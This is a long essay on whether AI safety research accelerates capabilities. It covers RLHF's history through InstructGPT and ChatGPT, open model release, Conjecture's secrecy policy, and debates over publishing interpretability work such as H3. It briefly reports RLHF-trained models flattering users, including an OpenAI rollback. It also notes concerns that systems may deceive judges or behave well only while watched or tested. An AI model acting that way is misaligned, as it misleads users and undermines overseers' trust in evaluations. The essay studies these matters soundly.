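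*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay from 2025 or later, tells engineers never to work at a leading AI company, even on safety, because most of the safety research there either helps the company build stronger models or gives it an excuse to build them. The author once accepted that such a job was the best way to learn machine learning, but a coworker pointed out how hard these jobs are to get. The author now argues that anyone good enough to be a machine learning researcher at one of these companies is probably good enough to do valuable research elsewhere, and that the companies are poor places to learn because they offer little mentoring and have high staff turnover. The essay does recommend several independent groups that experiment on AI models, including METR and Redwood Research, so people could follow its advice and still do hands-on machine learning.

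Others defend capabilities work on grounds of safety. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* considers someone who thinks that superhuman AI built from language models would be safer than other kinds. In a made-up example, such an AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, any other kind has a 60% chance, and there is a 70% chance that the first superhuman AI will be built from language models. The total risk is 32%. If work on language models raised that 70% to 77%, the risk would fall to about 29%. The essay warns that such figures are arbitrary, and that one more researcher may make little difference to a method that so many people already work on. The calculation also leaves out the harm of having less time to prepare.

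*Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who began a PhD in AI safety in Germany and left, is the most direct recent answer to the student. The author complains that a doctorate takes three to seven years, that university researchers often lack the computing power for their ideas, that most papers have no effect on the world, and that many students become unhappy. The author grants that students are free to develop their own judgement, and that a safety-minded student may take a place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety. A reader replied that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get. Fear of speeding up AI is not among the author's reasons for leaving. The author would rather see people work at or near the leading AI companies, where they can learn which safety problems are urgent and put their solutions into practice.

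## Learning from human feedback: safety work that reached commercial products

In June 2017, a few months after MIRI announced that it would keep its exploratory research private, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a practical way to train AI systems on human judgements. OpenAI later used this method to turn its language models into products, including ChatGPT. Fear of speeding up AI had not stopped these researchers from doing hands-on machine learning, so their work is a good test of whether the fear was justified.

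Paul Christiano, who led the project, had been writing about the idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to do what they rated highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive, so they had little interest in the problems he expected to come next. For example, people may be unable to judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, or the system may behave well only until it can get away with behaving badly.

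### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to increase a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody knows how to write down a score for scrambling an egg well, and a program may earn a badly chosen reward without doing what its builders wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people supply the goal by comparing examples of behaviour.

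A person watches two video clips of the program in action, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good or decline to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is

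P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, while totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

The program then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can. Meanwhile, people keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model keeps learning from their choices. These later comparisons matter because the program may exploit gaps in what the reward model has learned. When the team collected comparisons only at the beginning, a program playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

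Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched programs trained on the real reward. The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program improved substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, one standard algorithm did better with human feedback than with the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

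The team also trained programs on tasks that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years, though on much simpler tasks, so the main advance was the low cost. An Atari run needed about $25 of computing and five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

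### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano already wanted to use the method on language models. In mid-2017 he and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford built a prototype, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language was the right place to study alignment. In 2018 he started a larger team, which in 2019 finished its first language project using human feedback. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the work until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some team members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, eventually under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

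In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which they described as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. A model trained this way continues a piece of text, which is often not what a user wants. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it responded with three more story assignments, while their new model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

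OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the feedback. The contractors first wrote good responses to a range of requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these responses. Then they ranked several responses to the same request, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly. Apart from the initial imitation, this was the 2017 method, applied to text instead of video clips.

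Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had some examples to guide it. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was not measurably less biased than GPT-3, and it usually followed instructions even when they were harmful.

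The improvement also took little computing, with the reinforcement learning stage for the largest model using less than 2% of the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, the company would currently gain more from aligning its existing models than from training bigger ones. They were pleased that companies would have little reason to leave such a method out. But a safety method that companies want to adopt because customers like the result will also help them sell AI.

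InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, but feedback training initially made it worse on several standard language tests. The team recovered most of that loss by mixing in some of the kind of training GPT-3 had originally received. GPT-3 could also do many of the same tasks if users phrased their requests carefully. Much of the gain therefore came from making existing abilities easier to use, which a commercial product needed.

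### ChatGPT and the case against the alignment team

In November 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a language model trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. A few days later it released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot also trained with human feedback. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, having grown faster than any previous consumer application.

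In an online discussion soon afterwards, one safety researcher blamed this partly on the alignment team, saying its work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. The researcher said ChatGPT was making Google a much stronger competitor in AI and bringing many billions of dollars into rival AGI projects, and wanted people in safety to choose projects that do not advance general capabilities.

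The person who replied was almost certainly Christiano, since another participant credited that person with the early work on human feedback, and Christiano made many of the same arguments under his own name. He thought ChatGPT caused so much excitement because OpenAI offered it to everyone at its own expense. Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. So he thought critics should object to companies deliberately generating publicity, not to safety research that makes a product better. He wasn't sure OpenAI had sought the publicity, but thought it clearly hadn't worried much about it.

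Christiano also thought a rule against side effects would exclude too much. A company cannot easily sell a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions or confidently states falsehoods, so progress on either problem makes AI more valuable. The critic answered that commercial value and general capability are different, and that some research on honesty, for instance, improves only safety. But the critic also counted helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities. By that standard, InstructGPT was capabilities research, even though it scored slightly lower on some standard tests.

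### GPT-3 was no accident

Christiano accepted that people concerned about safety had probably sped up AI, mainly by helping to train GPT-3. He thought AI researchers had long put too much effort into clever ideas and too little money into making networks bigger. GPT-3 corrected this sooner than might otherwise have happened. But the people responsible had deliberately set out to make what they expected to be a large advance in capabilities, so a researcher who wants to avoid speeding up AI by accident can learn little from their decision.

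Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) supports this, explaining that several of the company's future founders worked out in 2019 how predictably AI improves with more computing and data, and then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of those results. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been Christiano's manager in 2017 and had persuaded him to start with real human feedback rather than a computer simulation of it. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

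However, GPT-3 was connected to the feedback research. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that his team wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. In a later recorded conversation, he said the whole reason for scaling up the models was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, added that the safety team had wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take its concerns seriously. The feedback research thus helped motivate the larger models, and that may have sped up AI more than the method itself did. A rule based only on whether a published method improves AI would miss this effect.

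### Christiano's defence and its critics

In his January 2023 essay, Christiano stood by his work on RLHF. He thought it hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone had implemented the basic solution. Warnings that feedback training would eventually fail were unlikely to attract much interest until someone had built it and seen it fail. More ambitious proposals also depend on human feedback. In "debate", for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and have to learn from expensive human verdicts. He feared that the alternative was an alignment community that avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, and so would be badly prepared to put its ideas into practice when it mattered.

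He gave three reasons why he thought the method had not sped up AI much. Companies could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers. They would also have adopted feedback training eventually, as it became more valuable. Finally, if researchers had avoided the method and AI had stayed awkward to use, people would have kept underestimating it, and progress would have been more sudden once they noticed. He compared avoiding useful safety work to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

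One commenter on Christiano's essay, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that feedback training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. GPT-3 had been out for well over a year, he said, and in that time no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own version. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. He believed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn billions of dollars of investment.

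Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought most of the excitement came from easy access, a chat format that suited ordinary users, and the public's failure to notice earlier progress. He thought people would have discovered how good the models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. He also expected that OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training a model on examples of good conversations. By the end of the exchange, they estimated that AGI would arrive weeks rather than years sooner because of ChatGPT.

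Nobody had released two chatbots that differed only in feedback training, so it remained unclear how much the training itself had contributed. Some readers compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's earlier models from their own experience. One found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating demonstrations and highly rated answers. Another thought ChatGPT was roughly equal to text-davinci-003, but that model had also gone through feedback training, so the similarity does not show that the training was unimportant. Text-davinci-003 may also have learned from different data than text-davinci-002.

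Habryka thought he had found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile to some users. One knowledgeable observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Others suspected that Microsoft had done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

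In a more controlled comparison, Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a baseline model that had only imitated human demonstrations. This suggests that Christiano underestimated the benefit of the feedback stage. But the contractors were judging single answers, so the result does not measure how many people would have used a free chatbot that was somewhat worse. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that feedback training might matter most for preventing very bad answers, which can determine whether a company is willing to release a product.

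Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or done harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma, but it also implies that the work could have done harm by advancing capabilities sooner, even if others would eventually have developed RLHF.

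Christiano thought a better argument against his work was that he could have waited. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but they needed models around 100 times larger. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF therefore could not begin when he had hoped. In the meantime, he might have worked on something better suited to small models and let others develop RLHF when they needed it.

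### The assistant that Anthropic did not release

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It began offering Claude to customers in early 2023, when the best public systems were closer to Claude's level. Anthropic also generally did not publish research aimed at improving capabilities, because it did not want to speed up AI.

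Perrigo's *TIME* profile, *Inside Anthropic*, places the decision about releasing Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune to his company, which then had about 50 people, but he worried about the consequences. He repeated this explanation on a podcast in early 2026, saying that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He gave this account years later and has a reputation to protect, but it fits Anthropic's statement from March 2023.

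Anthropic was deliberately avoiding publicity, which did not require it to give up experiments. MIRI's policy had also allowed secret experiments, but Anthropic was working on the kind of system that other companies would soon sell, so its results were more likely to apply to their products.

Christiano is therefore right that a company can train such an assistant without causing a stir. But Anthropic's restraint lasted less than a year and did not prevent the race. Once several companies knew how to build an assistant like Claude, any one of them could release it. News of Claude may even have encouraged OpenAI. One person in a later LessWrong discussion believed that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI staff, and gave a roughly 30% chance that ChatGPT owed a good deal to somebody seeing or hearing about a demonstration. If this guess is right, holding back a product may do little to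 slow competitors who learn that it exists.

### How people regard feedback training now

In 2023, Anthropic said it considered RLHF safety research despite its economic value, because later methods depended on it. One was Constitutional AI, which needs less human feedback because a model judges answers by written principles. Anthropic thought these techniques might already be largely sufficient if alignment turned out to be easy. If it turned out to be hard, much more work would be needed, and a system might one day learn to deceive the people judging it.

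By 2025 training on human feedback was a standard part of making a chatbot, and its weaknesses were well known. A model trained to please the people who rate its answers may flatter them instead of telling them the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Christiano never regarded the method as a complete solution to alignment, and few safety researchers now do.

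Learning from human feedback is no longer the most important use of reinforcement learning for making models more capable. Since late 2024, companies have made large gains in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for answers that a computer can verify as correct. Human feedback remains useful where no such check exists, such as in judging whether advice is tactful or an explanation is clear.

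The accusation that feedback research sped up AI persists. In a long critique of Anthropic's founders, written in 2025 or later, one writer argues that RLHF made GPT models only superficially safe, which made it possible to sell them. But the writer thinks that whichever company came first would probably have fixed the same superficial problems under pressure from customers and regulators. If that is right, the feedback research cannot have made much difference to when such products appeared. The writer therefore puts more blame on the rapid scaling that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3.

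### What the researchers could have known in 2017

Christiano and colleagues expected their method to be useful well beyond safety, and its potential side effect of advancing AI capabilities was easy to see in their 2017 paper. They wrote in the opening paragraph that being able to learn goals too complex to specify by hand would greatly expand the possible impact of deep reinforcement learning, and could extend the reach of machine learning in general. They concluded that their work was a step towards practical applications.

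The size of the commercial effect was much harder to foresee. The 2017 experiments involved simulated robots and old video games, and the first attempt with a language model that summer was disappointing. Google's researchers had only just introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. To predict in 2017 that learning from human feedback would help create a chatbot with 100 million users, someone would also have needed to foresee several other advances, including much larger language models.

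Habryka recalled arguing for about two years before January 2023 that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembered it, Christiano doubted this because companies focused on capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable. Habryka admitted that he might have some details wrong. If his memory is right, at least one person had identified the danger before ChatGPT, and Christiano's reason for dismissing it was mistaken, since those companies had been slow to see the opportunity.

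By then the 2017 paper was already public, but OpenAI's alignment team could still decide how far to develop the method for commercial use. It had much better evidence than in 2017, because it had seen the method work on language models and knew that OpenAI had paying customers for GPT-3. A safety researcher worried about speeding up AI could have published the backflip results in 2017 and still had good reason to hesitate over InstructGPT.

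## Conjecture's secrecy rules and the dispute over publishing interpretability research

OpenAI published its method for training on human feedback but did not release its strongest models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, released its language models in full and argued that this would help safety. According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a time the world's largest open-source language model.

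In 2019 Leahy spent about two weeks reproducing GPT-2, without much experience of deep learning. By one account, people at MIRI then convinced him that releasing the result would set a bad precedent.

### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a 2021 post that InfoQ (2021) attributed to Leahy, begins by arguing that safety researchers need access to large models. They cannot explain what happens inside a model without the model itself, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, which few people outside rich companies could access. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be little more than a scaled-up GPT-3, in which case early study of such models would be especially useful. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and had not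 done so. But it would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

EleutherAI also thought it was too late for secrecy. By its estimate, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that building such a model was simple and mostly a matter of money. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was already public, so withholding the data would achieve little. EleutherAI also did not think that keeping language models scarce would protect the public from machine-written propaganda, and it compared the models to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with.

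Another researcher's later estimate partly supports the point about lateness. The researcher guessed that if OpenAI had published its training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months sooner (with a range of one to six months), and a GPT-3-sized model from Meta about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). Withholding code seems to slow volunteers somewhat, but well-funded companies hardly at all.

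This argument justifies copying something that several companies already have, but not publishing new ideas, which Leahy and Black had to worry about at their next organization.

### Conjecture's policy

Leahy and Black later helped found Conjecture, the alignment company that in 2023 warned people not to speed up AGI. Conjecture said that a major reason for starting a company, instead of just giving EleutherAI more computing power, was that alignment needed well-coordinated organizations. Because its staff trained and experimented on large models, Conjecture expected some staff to discover ways to make AI more capable. In 2022 it shared its internal policy for handling such discoveries, hoping that other organizations would hold it to the rules and perhaps adopt similar ones.

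The policy covered only information that might bring AGI sooner, such as code or a theory that helps to train networks faster. But employees also had to hide Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, a published technique for faster training, because revealing it might draw more outside attention to the technique. This was much stricter than EleutherAI's view that little harm remains once a paper is out.

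| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organization | Everyone on the project must agree to make it public, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

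Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. He and the project's leader chose the secrecy level for each new project, and anything that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Any employee could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger, among others, as outside judges of releases.

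Conjecture explained its strict rules with a calculation. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is 74%. The chance falls to 21% if each person's is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. These figures assume that people leak independently, but they show why Conjecture did not want to tell its whole staff everything.

Conjecture's policy was to dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, or a colleague did if Leahy was the suspect. The policy was meant to prevent accidental leaks and would not have stopped a spy. Conjecture warned employees that shared documents keep their editing history and told them not to brag about secret work to romantic partners. It also expected secrecy to be lonely, since most of its staff were young immigrants who socialized mainly with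 each other and talked mainly about work. Two employees volunteered as confidants.

In some ways Conjecture's policy improved on MIRI's 2018 secrecy rule. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI had struggled to tell which of its ideas came from Soares. Conjecture tried to avoid this problem by attaching secrecy to whole projects and their code, since individual ideas are very hard to track. It also wanted employees to be able to keep secrets without losing their colleagues' respect. Like MIRI's rule, though, the policy restricted what people said about experiments but let them keep running them.

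### Soares's case for closing interpretability research

Researchers disagreed most about whether this kind of secrecy should apply to interpretability. The dispute centred on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding the parts responsible for particular behaviour. In 2023 Nate Soares wrote that he still supported such work but did not think all of it should stay in the open indefinitely. He argued that once researchers understand AI well enough to significantly advance the frontier of capabilities, they should share what they know only within a network of people from several organizations who have promised not to use it that way.

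He did not think the field had reached that point. He guessed that it was not close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and that closing it now would hinder its growth, which he considered important. But he expected that if interpretability researchers ever came to understand AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first. They would then have to keep their work private before they had reached that understanding. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capabilities research that companies were doing openly.

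One reader thought this underestimated the harm of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for a few great insights. The reader saw interpretability as a set of tools that improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with cars and with the software for training neural networks. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

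Another reader had doubted that interpretability did much to advance capabilities, since most advances in machine learning came from scale or from trying changes to see what worked. But Oliver Habryka and others had pointed out to the reader that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow. Companies might then use interpretability to make better guesses about which changes to try.

### Whether to publish

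Earlier that year, two alignment researchers had asked colleagues whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all. In favor of publishing, they argued that alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, that newcomers need published research to enter the field, and that researchers check their findings more carefully when outsiders will see them. They also argued that such research could advance capabilities by directly revealing a better design, inspiring someone else to invent one, or giving engineers tools to find faults faster. They knew of no case in which it had directly revealed a better design, but interpretability research had been a core motivation for two recent capabilities papers, as their authors had confirmed.

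The two researchers expected a few findings to account for most of the harm and most of the good. Publishing five minor results without incident is therefore little evidence that publishing a major one is safe. They recommended showing potentially dangerous work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered fundamental insights into how networks work the riskiest, and thought one more example of a known kind of mechanism carried very little risk.

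Their colleagues disagreed with each other. One thought that real safety would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected that much understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that most methods for making a network easier to interpret had made it perform worse. He also thought it is often better not to do work that is too dangerous to publish.

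Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, wanted the field to be large and thriving, and strongly opposed secrecy. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help people build stronger models, but that trying to predict indirect effects was paralysing. He often met newcomers who were very worried about speeding up AI, and told them that a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous advance.

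James Payor went further than Soares. He admired Anthropic's work on the internal mechanisms of transformers but thought publishing it had been pretty harmful, and he wanted researchers to keep such findings within their own groups. When someone objected that the work had attracted many talented people to interpretability, Payor answered that it had also attracted people who wanted to build better models, and that invitation-only workshops could recruit talented people to interpretability with much less risk.

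### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The main evidence that interpretability can help capabilities is *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, December 2022), which presented a language model component called H3. H3 was intended as an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

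A state space model avoids this by reading one token at a time and keeping a running summary. At step i, it combines the old summary xᵢ₋₁ with the new input uᵢ to get a new summary and an output yᵢ:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Training sets the values of A, B, C and D. On long texts, such models need far less computation than attention-based ones, but they were worse at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues turned to Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Anthropic's researchers had argued that this mechanism explains most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, so Fu and colleagues tested small models on two tasks that involved looking up what followed an earlier token. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special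 marker. In the other, it was given a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and had to output 2, the number that had followed the first "a".

Attention scored 100% on both tasks. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the marker task, where guessing would give 5%, and 86% and 78% on the letters-and-numbers task, where guessing would give 25%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and the ability to compare tokens that are far apart.

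They built H3 to supply both. It makes three versions of the input, called Q, K and V, and combines them as

output = Q × L(S(K) × V)

where S is a state space model that remembers the last few tokens and L is one that can hold on to something for the rest of the text. When H3 reads the 2 in the example, S still holds the "a" before it. Multiplying S(K) by V then works like a gate that lets the 2 through to L. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q opens a second gate and the 2 comes out. H3 scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on the other.

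H3 also did well on real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, a pure H3 model reached a perplexity of 21.0, against 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the older state space models. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest had a higher average score than transformers of the same size on a standard set of language tests. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

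So interpretability helped to produce a better component, but it is less clear how much. The letters-and-numbers task came from a 2016 paper on neural network memory, and H3's multiplications came from an existing shortcut for attention. Much of the training speed came from a new way of using graphics chips, which had nothing to do with induction heads. Another hybrid in the same experiments, which combined two layers of attention with an older state space model, reached 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer was therefore available without H3.

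EleutherAI's releases, which were supposed to enable safety research, also helped Fu and colleagues develop more efficient models. The researchers trained their larger models on the Pile, a collection of text that EleutherAI had published, and used GPT-Neo as one of their main comparisons.

In 2023, someone posted about H3 on a forum for alignment researchers, calling it a real-world example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. The poster doubted that it would shorten timelines much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of it. A reader replied that people had claimed such successes before and that, as far as they knew, none had led to an advance that held up in larger models. The reader admitted that this was weak reassurance, because few new designs of any kind hold up, so each failure reveals little, and a single success could matter a great deal.

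H3 was soon out of date. About a year after H3, "selective" models such as Mamba replaced its fixed machinery with a summary that changes according to the input. Tri Dao, who had co-led the work on H3, was one of Mamba's two authors. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap with attention in language and describes its software for graphics chips as a direct ancestor of later versions. Some companies have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention, including AI21's Jamba in 2024. There is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has used H3 in a leading model, although they do not disclose enough about their designs to rule it out.

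### Has any leading model gained?

Shortly after the H3 paper, a safety researcher, apparently Dan Hendrycks, wrote that he could not name a case of interpretability making a state-of-the-art model more accurate. He also blamed the InstructGPT team for hastening ChatGPT, so he was not generally inclined to excuse safety researchers. He regarded interpretability as reliably beneficial because it had shown no measurable effect on performance. Someone in the same discussion cited H3 as a sign that this might change.

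The claim is too strong as history, because hands-on interpretability work had already improved a leading model by 2013. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites work from that year in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of looking inside networks to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. They examined the network whose 2012 win had made neural networks famous, saw that its first layers were missing useful detail, and changed those layers.

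But such cases are rare. Chris Olah, who helped to create the field, argued that this is because designing a network from an understanding of its parts has to compete with automated trial and error, which is hard to beat. He therefore expected interpretability to help with safety well before it sped up capabilities. The best example he could name of it improving capabilities was a study that traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to the way networks enlarge pictures.

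Hendrycks's claim is also little guide to the future. If interpretability had not improved models because it was still primitive, it would not have made them much safer either, and both could change together. One participant in the debate over H3 thought capabilities would gain more, because improving AI is easier than aligning it and far more people are trying. Another replied that safety could gain more for the same reasons, since a single workable approach to a hard problem could help a lot, while one more method may add little where people already know many.

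### The plea to stop publishing

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (May 2024), Tamsin Leake asked for much wider secrecy. Leake argued that almost any idea about AI helps the people building it more than the people trying to align it, because the builders are more numerous and have the easier task. Leake therefore wanted researchers to share ideas only in private with alignment researchers they trusted, even if the ideas were already public, because drawing attention to them could still spread them further. Leake admitted that no good system for private sharing existed, and advised people who could not keep their ideas to themselves to think about something other than AI.

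Leo Gao, EleutherAI's co-founder, sympathized with the caution but thought Leake greatly overestimated how easy it is to help capabilities. He argued that researchers have more ideas than they can test and mostly ignore other people's unless strong experiments support them, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. He thought fear of saying things already harmed discussion of alignment, and that fear of even thinking about capabilities did more harm. Soares had described similar self-censorship at MIRI in 2018, but had offered secrecy as the solution.

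Another critic asked where to draw the line, since generating music and building a better model of how monkeys see both count as capabilities. If those are dangerous because they bring money into AI, the critic saw no principled way to avoid condemning science and technology in general.

A third reply was a calculation. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally good at research. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. If they instead stopped publishing and this halved their speed, safety progress would fall by 50%. The 50% was only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that Leake's advice makes sense only if secrecy slows safety research only slightly, or if safety researchers are unusually good at advancing capabilities. Somebody offered RLHF as an example of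 the latter, but the person who had made the calculation was sceptical of it.

Habryka defended part of the plea. He argued that an AI that does what its developer wants in the short term may still be dangerous later, and that research that makes such an AI more useful also makes it more profitable to build the next one. Leake said she mainly wanted people to weigh the effects of publishing instead of doing it automatically. She thought it was usually good to publish on subjects such as decision theory and what goals an AI should have. So the research she most wanted to keep private involved working with existing models, which would have given a student who followed her advice a strong reason to prefer theory.

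### What companies publish and withhold

By 2026, interpretability had contributed to models from a leading company, though modestly as far as outsiders can tell. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the discovery of "attention sinks" as one example. Transformers direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, apparently because it has to go somewhere when nothing else is relevant. Models that drop those tokens to save memory break down, and keeping them fixes the problem. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, includes a related feature that lets the model attend to nothing. Nobody has shown that this feature made a large difference to what the model can do.

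Interpretability may do more to help companies sell AI. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that companies avoid using AI in some high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes, and that the law effectively bars opaque systems from certain uses, such as mortgage decisions that a lender must be able to explain. He wanted interpretability mainly for safety, but a tool that made AI usable in those areas would attract money to the field, much as feedback training did.

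AI companies differ in how much they invest in interpretability research. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind said in March 2025 it was giving mechanistic interpretability lower priority. Its researchers had found that a popular method did worse than simpler ones at detecting harmful requests. The decision was about usefulness, not fear of speeding up AI. Anthropic has continued to publish detailed interpretability research. It also used such methods to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, partly to see how far the model's good behaviour depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

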